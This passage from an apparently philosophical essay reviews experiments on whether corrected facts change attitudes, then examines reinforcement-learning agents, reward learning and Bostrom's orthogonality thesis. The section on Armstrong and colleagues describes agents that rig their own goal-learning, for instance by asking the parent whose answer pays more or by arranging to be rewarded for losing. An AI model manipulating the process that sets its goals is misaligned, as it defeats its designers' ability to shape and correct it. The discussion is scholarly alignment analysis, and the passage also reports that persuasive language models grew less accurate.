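Barrera and colleagues think that any talk of immigration, true or false, made voters give the subject more weight, and that this helped Le Pen. Their best evidence is that the official figures alone raised her support by 5 points among people who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants, even though the figures were better than they had expected. In the control group, people with gloomier beliefs about refugees were more likely to support her, so good news should have reduced her support. Perhaps it did, but the extra attention to immigration outweighed the loss. If so, an attitude can look unchanged when two opposing effects cancel out.

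Studies in the United States found a similar gap. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues recruited 1,203 people through a polling firm and 2,983 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, for *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*. Some participants read about birdwatching. The rest read an article about Donald Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising, and some versions of the article included FBI figures showing a long decline. Participants then rated how crime had changed on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more crime. In the polling sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without the figures and 3.31 with them. When the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures, his supporters averaged 3.62, which was still lower than without the figures.

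The fact-check moved Trump supporters' beliefs towards the FBI's figures but didn't measurably change their opinion of Trump. Supporters who saw it rated the article as less fair than those who saw his claims uncorrected, and in the polling sample they also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate.

In a second experiment, the same team asked people to watch the first presidential debate and questioned them as soon as it ended. Everybody saw Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half also read a correction saying that unemployment had fallen in both states. The correction lowered Trump supporters' estimates of unemployment by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, among the 527 people in the final analysis, it had made no detectable difference to how they rated Trump or meant to vote, but his supporters were less likely to say that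 he had won the debate. As in France, the correction affected an opinion closely related to the disputed claim but not the overall preference.

None of this shows that these voters were unreasonable. A man who supports Trump for his views on judges has no obvious reason to stop supporting him over employment in Ohio. He might reasonably think Trump less honest, but he may already have allowed for exaggeration.

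### How many immigrants there are, and who they are

A policy attitude might depend on facts more directly than a vote does. People who want less immigration often overestimate how many immigrants there are. In one survey, which John Sides describes on the politics website Good Authority, Americans estimated on average that 28% of the population was foreign-born, when the true figure was 12%.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, told people the true immigrant share of the US population in seven experiments over 11 years. This changed people's beliefs about the share but did not consistently change their views of immigration. In one experiment, average estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who simply read the figure and by 11 points among people who had guessed first.

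An earlier version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), shows how misleading a single experiment could have been. On a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot), people in 2006 who only guessed the figure averaged 3.51, while those who guessed and were then told it averaged 3.74, so the correction had apparently made them more hostile. In 2008 it seemed to have the opposite effect, since people who guessed averaged 3.83 and people who read the figure averaged 3.53. Two larger experiments in 2010 showed little overall effect. The correction also did not reduce hostility more among people whose guesses had been far too high, although we would expect it to if their guesses were the source of their hostility.

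Hopkins and his colleagues suspect that people's attitudes often influence their factual estimates, rather than the reverse, so that someone who already dislikes immigration, when asked for a number, gives one that fits that attitude.

In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) had more success by telling people what immigrants are like. They asked Americans to estimate the share of the population who are immigrants, the share who are undocumented, and the proportions of immigrants who are unemployed, in prison, or unable to speak English. They then told half of the participants the true figures. People made large errors, guessing on average that about 24% of immigrants were unemployed when the figure was around 6%.

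The first experiment had 1,193 participants and the second had 802. Grigorieff and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers vary. Opinions closely tied to the figures, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens, became more favourable by 0.28 and 0.37 standard deviations in the two experiments. An effect of 0.28 would move a person from the middle of the control group to a position more favourable than about 61% of it. Support for admitting more legal immigrants rose by 0.13 and 0.16. Views on deportation and legalisation, and a combined measure of all the policy questions, barely changed at first.

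They grouped the opinion that there are too many immigrants in the country with beliefs. Nobody could check this opinion just by counting immigrants, because "too many" is an evaluation. Agreement with it fell in both experiments, though only a little in the first, so factual evidence did change an evaluative judgement.

The information affected people's behaviour less consistently than their stated opinions. Participants could promise part of a possible $10 prize to a charity that supports immigrants. In the second experiment, informed participants promised 42 cents more than the others, an increase of 36%, but in the first the difference could easily have been chance. The information did not make participants more willing to sign a petition for more green cards. The change in opinion lasted at least four weeks, however, so it was more than a passing mood. When 88% of the second group answered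 the questions again after that time, those who had seen the figures were still more favourable to immigrants. By then the combined policy measure also showed a small effect, of 0.12 standard deviations.

Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, argue that earlier corrections failed because they gave people irrelevant facts. When they told Americans how hard it is to immigrate legally, support for more open policies rose. But when Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, which sounds relevant, attitudes hardly moved. This result makes it harder to conclude that people care who immigrants are and not how many there are. In their subtitle, the researchers attribute the small effect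 to "Motivated Reasoning and Shifting Goalposts". For example, someone might object to immigrants because he thinks they live on benefits, learn that most don't, and then object that they take people's jobs. The belief about benefits may never have supported his attitude, or he may have had two objections and lost one.

### Arguments about meat, and conversations with machines

Facts about animals are closer to Mara's case. In a 2020 article in *Cognition*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. They randomly assigned each student's discussion class to cover either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Students in the meat classes read a philosopher's case for vegetarianism, discussed it, and could watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of them agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals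 is unethical, compared with 29% of those in the charitable giving classes.

Their behaviour changed too. The team had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% for students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% for the rest. This is unusually good evidence of a real change of attitude, because a student who only wanted to please the teacher could have given the expected answer and kept buying meat.

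But the reading for the classes combined facts about how farms treat animals with the moral claim that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason. Some students may have already accepted that claim and learned that it applied to the meat they ate, while others may have known about the farms but not the moral argument. Discussion with classmates may also have had an effect. The experiment shows that people can change their minds about meat after a mixture of facts and argument, but not how much the facts contributed.

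Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. The models persuaded people most when they packed their messages with factual claims. Telling a model to give facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

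This result seems to support the view that attitudes respond to evidence. The team also checked more than 466,000 of the claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. People moved towards a policy when a model gave them what looked like evidence for it, and they often couldn't tell whether it was true. They weren't necessarily irrational, since it can be reasonable to rely on a false report if you have no cause to doubt it. But it does mean that facts persuade people partly by making the speaker sound well informed.

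### Accusations that turn out to be false

If an attitude rests on a belief, it should disappear when the belief does. The political scientist Emily Thorson tested this by telling people something bad about a politician and then taking it back. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes one of her experiments. One group read a news article that contained a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. Another group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither. People who read the correction no longer believed the claim, but they still rated the candidate lower than people who had never heard it. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports such lingering effects in three experiments, even when the correction came immediately.

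Her doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), distinguishes two ways in which a false accusation can lower a candidate's rating even after it is corrected. Sometimes the accusation affects people's feelings more strongly than the correction does, mostly without their noticing, much as a nervous flyer who knows the plane is safe still grips the armrest. In other cases a person accepts that the claim was false but reasons that someone who attracts such accusations has probably done other bad things. This person has inferred a new factual belief, and whether the inference is good depends on how often people who are falsely accused are guilty of something else.

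Correcting a false claim can also leave an attitude further from the claim than it was before people heard it. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013), in *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, ran three experiments in which people learned that something good they had heard about a politician was untrue. They found that people then viewed the politician less favorably than if they had never heard the claim, which they call a "punishment effect". Perhaps people assumed that the politician had been taking false credit.

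A false claim about someone doesn't always keep affecting people's attitudes after it is retracted. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked people to form an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about him. Most were dull, such as that he likes to sing in the car, but one was damning. In the first experiment, which had 301 participants, the damning statement said that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read that this hadn't happened. In two of the team's three experiments, people who read the retraction discounted the story completely, but in the other it still lowered their opinion of him. An earlier study by the same group found no lingering effect in any of its four experiments.

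Mickelberg and colleagues also report that Thorson's effect appeared only when the politician belonged to the party that participants opposed. If so, it may depend on what else people are ready to believe about the accused. (The dissertation describes the unconscious kind of echo as crossing party lines, so the evidence on this point is mixed.)

A correction can do more than cancel a claim. In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, Mann and Ferguson (2015) told people about a man who broke into his neighbours' homes, rummaged through them and did damage. People formed a bad impression of him, then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he was searching for children trapped inside.

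People said they now liked him, but Mann and Ferguson wanted to know whether their spontaneous reactions had changed too. Psychologists measure such reactions indirectly, for instance by flashing a person's photograph just before an unfamiliar symbol and asking how pleasant the symbol is. These reactions can be hard to change. In a 2006 study, participants read that one group of people had massacred another, and then that the experimenters had mixed up the groups' names. They promptly reversed their stated opinions, but their spontaneous reactions hardly changed.

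The news that the supposed burglar had been rescuing children from a fire completely reversed people's spontaneous reactions to him. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mann explains that some participants learned instead that the man had once jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby. This produced a much smaller shift, although people in a pilot test had rated it as just as admirable as the fire rescue. The news of the fire had a larger effect because it changed the meaning of the break-ins. Across the seven experiments, the change in reactions depended on whether people reinterpreted what they already knew.

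A single new fact can sometimes change an attitude without any reinterpretation. Cone and Ferguson (2014) found in the six experiments of *He Did What?* that a fact can overturn a spontaneous reaction if people think it shows what someone is really like. This worked when a person with a good reputation turned out to have done something terrible, but the experiments didn't find an equally quick reversal from bad to good.

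Part of a first reaction to someone may remain even after the evaluation reverses completely. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022) tested reactions to a person who did harm in order to save someone. Once people understood the reason, their spontaneous evaluations became positive, but they still associated the person with threat. For example, you could admire a man for smashing a window to save a child and still feel tense around him.

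These results are evidence against a crude version of the mere-attitude reading, on which feelings respond to tone and repetition but not to the content of what people learn. The subway story and the fire story were equally flattering, but they had different effects because they related differently to the break-ins. A more careful defender of the reading could accept that feelings follow the content of beliefs quite closely, but deny that the beliefs give them any support.

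### From moral views to factual beliefs

Hopkins and his colleagues suspected that hostility to immigration inflates people's estimates of how many immigrants there are. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested whether moral views shape factual beliefs in this way in "What Dilemma? Moral Evaluation Shapes Factual Belief" (2013). In their surveys, the more strongly people thought an act was wrong in itself, the more harm and the less good they expected it to do. Opponents of the death penalty, for example, tended to think that it is wrong in principle and that it fails to deter crime. Supporters tended to reject both claims, even though a punishment could be wrong and still deter crime.

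A survey can't show which opinion came first, so in a further experiment Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned the effects of capital punishment, but readers changed their beliefs about its costs and benefits to match the essay they had read.

This resembles the reasoning that Dorr called wishful thinking, but without the premise that made Edgar's inference seem reasonable. Nobody had told these readers that if the death penalty is wrong, it doesn't deter. They were probably avoiding the discomfort of opposing something that does good, though they might have had their own reason to connect the penalty's morality with its effectiveness, such as a belief that unjust institutions usually work badly. The result doesn't help cognitivists much either, since on their view the readers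 changed one belief to match another that had little bearing on it.

The same influence complicates a famous experiment on what people do when they run out of reasons. In the 1990s Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards, and never do it again. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of deformed babies or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and suffered no emotional damage. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was.

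Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. People give up the facts they cited but keep their disapproval, which seems to show that the disapproval is not based on those facts.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in "The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark" (2015). They asked participants whether they believed that the couple had come to no harm. Many of those who condemned the couple didn't believe it, even though the interviewer had stipulated it, because they thought that a brother and sister who did this would probably suffer for it eventually. Others appealed to a principle that incest is wrong whether or not it does harm. Hardly anyone condemned the act without giving one of these reasons. On this account, the original experiment didn't test what happens when people give up a factual belief, because most of them still believed that the act was harmful.

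Given Liu and Ditto's results, Haidt could reply that people may have refused to believe Julie and Mark were unharmed because they already thought the couple had done wrong. They would then sincerely believe in the harm, but their disapproval wouldn't depend on it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues argued in 2020 that Royzman's team had also been too ready to credit people with principles, since many people who endorse a principle in a questionnaire don't mention it unprompted or apply it consistently. It's hard to settle this by asking people for their reasons. A better test would be to convince some of them, with evidence instead of a stipulation, that such couples come to no harm, and then see whether they still disapprove.

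### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the attitudes depended on the corrected facts to different degrees. Participants disliked the supposed burglar only because of the break-ins, so an innocent explanation of the break-ins left them no reason to dislike him. Trump's supporters had many reasons for supporting him. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the fact-check lowered their estimates of crime by about one point. If each one-point drop lowered their rating of Trump by a tenth of a point, that rating should have fallen by about 0.1 on a five-point scale.

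The experiment couldn't have detected a change that small. In that sample, Trump supporters who saw the fact-check rated him 0.21 lower than those who saw only his claims, with a margin of error of about ±0.25. This is consistent with no effect, and also with a somewhat larger effect than the calculation predicts. So such results don't show that facts couldn't affect the voters' attitudes.

The strength of the existing attitude also seems to matter. Nobody had an opinion about John before the experiment, but in the French control group, 81% of those who had voted for Le Pen in 2012 meant to do so again, compared with 24% of everyone else. A short text is a small addition to years of news, family arguments and loyalty. Strong attitudes can also have little room to move further in one direction. Clinton's supporters already rated Trump at about 1.4 out of 5, so learning of another of his errors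 could hardly lower their rating. Likewise, Grigorieff and colleagues found that most of their effects came from Republicans and others who began with negative views of immigrants. We might have expected the reverse if strong opinions always resisted unwelcome facts, but Democrats already had favourable views.

Results also depend on the measure. Votes can miss a change in attitude, since someone can think much less of a candidate and still prefer her to her rivals. Questions about who won a debate, or why refugees come, can pick up smaller changes. Spontaneous reactions, stated opinions, donations and restaurant receipts can each suggest a different attitude in the same person, and it isn't obvious which one the person really holds. Someone who says immigration is good for the country but won't sign a petition may be insincere, or may just dislike signing petitions.

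### Why experiments can't settle whether a change was rational

Suppose a team gives a thousand people the findings about lobsters and another thousand an article about birdwatching, and more of the first group come to disapprove of boiling lobsters. The random assignment would show that the findings caused the difference, but not how. Some readers may have reasoned from a general objection to causing pain, as Mara perhaps did. Others may have felt queasy at the mention of electric shocks. Both kinds of reader would give the same answer, so the average would be the same whatever the proportion of each.

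Better designs can separate some of these cases. The team could give a third group an equally unpleasant article that has no bearing on pain, much as Mann and Ferguson used the subway rescue. It could later tell some readers that the experiments were fraudulent, and see who goes back to approving. A reader who loses both the belief and the disapproval probably based the disapproval on the belief. But this is evidence only that the attitude depended on the belief, not that the belief was a good reason for it. A woman who dislikes her doctor because he reminds her of a schoolteacher might stop disliking him on learning that the teacher was kind, but what she believed about the teacher was never a good reason to dislike the doctor.

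To say that a change was rational, we also need a standard for how much the fact should have mattered, and the data don't contain one. Decision theory provides a partial standard, but only if we know what each person values, which most of these experiments didn't measure. If Stevenson was right, judging that a fact is relevant is itself an evaluation. Any researcher who was disappointed that French voters kept supporting Le Pen was relying on a view about which facts should affect a vote.

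The same problem arises when a person's attitude doesn't change. Someone who reads about the lobsters and still approves may be ignoring the evidence, may have already believed that lobsters feel pain, or may think that the pleasure of eating them outweighs their pain. Only the first is clearly failing to respond to evidence, though many people would criticise the third on moral grounds.

An experimenter could avoid part of this difficulty by letting participants set the standard. Before showing them the evidence, she could ask which discoveries would change their minds about boiling lobsters, and by how much. If a participant says that evidence of pain would turn him against it, then accepts such evidence without changing his mind, he has failed by his own standard, unless he has thought of something new in the meantime. A defender of the mere-attitude reading could accept even this result.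 He would say that the participant had predicted his own feelings badly, and would ask why that should count as a failure of reason.

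## Machines built with separate beliefs and goals

The experiments on people couldn't measure participants' beliefs separately from their values. Engineers can build machines in which the two are separate, and change one without changing the other. The clearest examples use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores called rewards.

In the simplest design, a world model predicts what will probably follow from each action, a reward function scores outcomes, and a value function estimates how much future reward to expect from a situation. In chess, the world model covers the rules and the opponent's likely replies. The reward function might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the value function rates positions before the game ends.

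The Bellman equation connects the three. In words, a situation is worth the immediate reward for the best available action, plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. In symbols,

*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over actions *a*, of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the sum, over next situations *s*′, of *P*(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) × *V*(*s*′)].

*R* is the reward function, *P* is the world model's probability, and *V* is the value function. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

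Suppose a robot stands at a fork and γ is 0.9. Going left leads on the next step to a prize of 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to nothing. Going right leads on the next step to a sure 5. The two actions are worth

left: 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.1

right: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

So the robot goes left. Then its camera picks up signs that somebody usually takes the prize, and the world model lowers the probability that the prize is there to 0.2. Going left is now worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, so the robot goes right. The reward function still assigns 10 to the prize and 5 to the alternative.

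This is Jeffrey's formula with a discount for delay. The robot's preference for going left was a derived attitude, since it depended on the score for the prize and a belief about where the prize was. The reward function, *R*, serves as a basic attitude. Evidence can't change it because the equation has no rule for revising it. Hume thought people were like this too. But the robot shows only that a mind of the kind Hume described is possible, because engineers chose to build it this way.

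The robot's estimate of 8.1 seems better described as a belief about future reward than as one of Altham's besires. The estimate could be too high or too low, like a belief, and it sends the robot left, like a desire. But it sends the robot left only because the program picks the action with the highest estimate. A program that picked the lowest could use the same estimates and send the robot right, so the motivation seems to come from the rule for choosing.

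### Learners without a world model

Many reinforcement learners have no world model. They store a value for each action in each situation and adjust it after they act. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the best-known method, Q-learning. After each action, the program works out an error,

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

and moves the stored value some way towards removing it. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value stored for the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value stored for the best action in the situation it led to. Over many trials, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

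Suppose a robot of this kind has stored 8.1 for turning left at the fork. Someone then repeatedly carries it straight into the left-hand room, where it never finds a prize. The value stored for the room falls to about 0, but the value stored for turning left stays at 8.1, because the program changes that number only after a left turn. On the robot's next trip left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 8.1 = −8.1. If the program corrects a tenth of the error each time, the stored value falls to 7.29. It drops below 4.5 only after the sixth such trip in a row.

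People sometimes behave like this. Someone moves the biscuits to a new cupboard but keeps opening the old one, though he could tell you where they are. Brandt's man who hates dogs, and still hates them after learning the statistics about dog bites, may be a more serious case.

Stored values don't fit neatly into the division between derived and basic attitudes. The robot favours going left without believing that left leads to a prize, so its attitude is basic by the definition used here. Yet experience produced that attitude and can correct it, much as experience corrected the woman's first liking for her charming colleague.

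### Changed rewards and changed routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people behave more like learners with a world model or without one. In the design described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, which had changed. In one condition, the rewards had been swapped. In the other, each final picture kept its reward, but the final pictures had been swapped, so each sequence now ended in the other's final picture. Finally, participants chose between the two starting pictures, which they hadn't seen since the change.

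In two studies, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. Someone who consulted a full, up-to-date world model would adjust equally well to both changes, and someone who relied on stored values would fail to adjust to either.

Momennejad and colleagues explained this with an intermediate method called the successor representation. A learner using this method stores predictions of how often one situation leads to each later one, discounted for delay, and multiplies them by the current rewards. For the robot at the fork, the stored prediction for going left would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 visits to the prize, which gives a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the robot learns that the prize has shrunk to 3, the value of going left immediately falls to 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. But if someone rearranges the passages, the 0.81 stays out of date until the robot travels the route again.

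Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, used a more lifelike task. In one part of the study, 130 people who drank little searched a virtual flat for hidden cash. After learning the best route, they started partway along, discovered a change, and then chose again from the beginning. They often switched routes when a large new reward made another route the best one. When the connections between places had changed, they switched no more reliably than in a control condition with no reason to switch.

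The results don't fit the simple successor representation, because people also adjusted when the new reward was in a place they had rarely visited. Musial and colleagues think participants probably stored predictions that assumed random wandering rather than their usual route, and mixed these with stored values. The researchers can't rule out that participants have a full world model but update it faster for rewards than for routes. In a virtual bar, where the rewards were glasses of a favourite drink, both heavy and light drinkers seemed to rely more on stored values.

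Both studies changed a fact, such as where the cash was. The participants presumably wanted cash throughout, so neither study tested a change in basic attitudes. The studies suggest that a derived attitude can lag behind the belief it depends on, and that the lag depends on which belief has changed. This may be one reason why correcting beliefs often leaves attitudes unchanged, although choosing a president is a very different task from choosing a route through a virtual flat.

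### When a trained system has goals

Anyone who attributes attitudes to a machine assumes that it has goals. Butlin contrasts two programs, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with correct ones. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the score. It could learn to make moves that earned no points immediately, because they led to positions where it could score later.

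According to Butlin, a system has goals if its outputs come from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how much an output contributes to later success. DQN has goals in this sense, while AlexNet only has a function, as a heart does. A system like DQN keeps its goals after engineers stop its learning, because its learning history still explains what it does. But if engineers trained a second system to copy DQN's moves from examples, the second system would have no goals, even if it played identically.

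That last result is hard to accept, since the two systems would respond to every situation alike. Butlin can answer that different standards apply to them. If both make a move that loses points, DQN has failed at what it was trained to do, while the copy may have copied DQN perfectly. This seems right as an account of their origins, but it matters less if we want to know how a system's choices will change with new information, because the copy's choices would change in the same way as DQN's.

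Butlin later argued, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that systems which use a world model to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons, while other reinforcement learners have only a minimal form of agency. The robot with a world model turned right because the prize had probably gone, and the robot with stored values had no comparable reason.

It is also hard to say where a trained system's basic attitudes are. The reward function is often a separate program that engineers use only during training, which makes it a weaker candidate than it first seemed. In his slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers which states of an AI system could be pleasant or unpleasant experiences if the system were conscious. He points out that in simple training without a world model, the reward arrives after the network has finished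 processing its input, so it changes the network's connections but not how the network handled that input. A better candidate is the part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that rates possible future positions, because its ratings affect which moves the program makes even when there is no reward signal.

If so, a trained system may have no part that corresponds to the robot's reward function, and the values it acquired in training may be the nearest thing it has to basic attitudes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argues that whether a system has it depends on the frame of reference, including where we draw the system's boundary. The system's basic attitudes are fixed scores if we count the training program as part of it, but values shaped by experience if we count only the network.

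### Learning what somebody wants

Good reward functions are hard to write. If a vacuum cleaner gets points for picking up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. Researchers have therefore designed machines that estimate the right reward function from what people do. But these machines shouldn't adopt the desires of the people they watch. If a machine watches someone make coffee every morning, "we don't want the robot to want coffee" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

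They proposed a game in which a person and a robot both score points according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. In their example, the person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If the robot considers every value of θ equally likely, 90 of one kind are worth 45 on average, so it should make 50 of each, which are worth 50. If the person makes two paperclips and the robot concludes only that θ is above one half, its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, which are now worth 67.5 on average.

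The robot's objective was always to get the person as much reward as possible. The evidence changed its belief about the person's preference, which Stevenson would call a belief about an attitude. This in turn changed the robot's preference for making paperclips, so evidence again changed a derived attitude. Similarly, a waiter who learns that a customer drinks coffee will want to bring coffee, without wanting any himself. If the person wanted to hurt somebody, better evidence about that preference would only make an obedient robot more helpful to them.

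Suppose this robot had watched Mara boil lobsters before she read about the experiments. She might not have minded hurting them, or she might have thought boiling didn't hurt them. In the 2016 model, the person and the robot both see the state of the world, and only the person's preferences are hidden. The model therefore doesn't allow for Mara having a false belief about lobsters, and the robot would have to conclude that she didn't mind hurting them. It would also have trouble explaining why she stopped, because the model assumes that θ never changes. To understand her, it would have to distinguish what she wanted from what she believed, like the onlooker in Stevenson's chess example.

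### Steering what one learns

If a machine learns its goal while acting on it, its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the child's goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is the goal.

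If the parents are bound to agree, the child can only find out what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable, because the goal depends on facts the learner can't affect. But if the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", he can choose his goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable.

A process can also be unriggable but still open to influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. Pressing the button doesn't change the probability that it will be rewarded for a white win or for a black win. Yet the machine gains by pressing it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

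Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as a program on a small grid, where each move took 0.1 off the score. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the program learned to visit the mother before collecting the banker's money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banking goal, but the program acquired that goal only if it asked her. When both parents would say "doctor", it learned to go straight to the money without asking either of them. Its goal therefore remained an even mixture of the two careers, under which the money was worth 5 and the program scored 4.9. Under the doctor goal, which both parents would have given it, the same behavior scored −0.1.

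Similarly, a person who loves lobster and suspects what the article says may decide not to read it. She still approves of eating lobster, but we wouldn't say her approval had withstood the evidence.

For non-cognitivists, this suggests a way to distinguish learning from manipulation without assuming that goals are true or false. A change of goal counts as learning only if the learner couldn't have steered it. But meeting this condition isn't enough to make the change a good one. Engineers could build a machine whose goal depends on last year's rainfall in Oslo. The machine couldn't affect the rainfall, and would find out its goal by discovering a fact, but the rainfall wouldn't be a reason to have that goal.

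Armstrong and colleagues suggest a counterfactual remedy. If engineers tell a machine to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If they tell it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had they never switched the machine on, it gains nothing by writing the goal itself. But the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. People may well want to modify it, since they also change their minds.

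### Goals in discarded concepts

New knowledge can also disrupt a goal that nobody is manipulating. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. The machine has lost the terms in which its programmers defined the goal, although the evidence hasn't shown that the goal is bad or unachievable.

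In De Blanc's simpler worked example, a machine thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's method looks for the translation between the old and new models that best preserves their predictions about movements and sensations. The new right-hand end corresponds to the old one, so the machine should stand there, as most people would expect. The new middle square corresponds about half to the old second square and half to the old third.

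The method works well for a goal at the end of the corridor but less well for one in the middle. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the method would assign about half the full value to standing on the new middle square. That might be sensible if the programmers wanted the machine to be roughly there, but not if they wanted it next to a socket. The method preserves predictions, which don't include why anybody cared about the square. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones.

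He adds that human beings face such crises too. Mara objects to causing pain. Suppose scientists decided that "pain" had covered several different states, and that lobsters have some of them but not others. Her objection wouldn't be refuted, but she would have to decide which of these states she objects to. The evidence would force her to revise a basic attitude but wouldn't determine how. This is a problem for the neat division between beliefs and goals at the fork, because a reward function has to score outcomes using terms that come from the world model.

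### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference seems to remove the division between beliefs and goals. It represents preferences as an agent's prior expectations about what it will experience, and the agent acts to make those expectations come true. A person "expects" a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and puts on a coat when it starts to fall. At the fork, the robot would start with a strong expectation of getting the prize, a weaker one of getting the 5, and hardly any of getting nothing. It would then take the path whose predicted results best matched these expectations.

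This theory represents everything as a probability, including preferences, but it can't let evidence change preferences in the way it changes beliefs. News that the prize has gone lowers the robot's prediction that it will find one. If the news also lowered the expectation that represents its preference, the robot would soon expect nothing and settle for it. The theory therefore still needs the distinction between directions of fit, since the robot revises its predictions to match what it observes but acts to make the world match its preferences.

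In some versions, the agent also learns its preferred expectations, so it comes to prefer what it is used to. Evidence would then change a basic attitude, but it wouldn't obviously support the new one, just as a prisoner who has grown used to his cell hasn't discovered that it is a good place to live. Other versions keep goals more distinct from beliefs. According to *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, reinforcement learning defines goals by a reward function, whereas a method called inductive planning defines them as states the agent intends to reach.

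### Whether intelligence brings goals with it

If a machine's goal is a separate part, engineers should be able to replace it with almost any other. They could score the prize at the fork at −10, and the robot would use the same world model to avoid it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a general claim of this kind in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a machine might have complete knowledge of lobsters and pain while its only goal was to make paperclips.

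Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. Suppose that believing pain is bad brings some desire to prevent it. A very intelligent machine might never form that belief, or it might have a stronger desire that overrides this one. But if careful thinkers can discover moral truths, a machine that was good at discovering truths would probably find them too, and his argument would then depend on the machine having a stronger desire.

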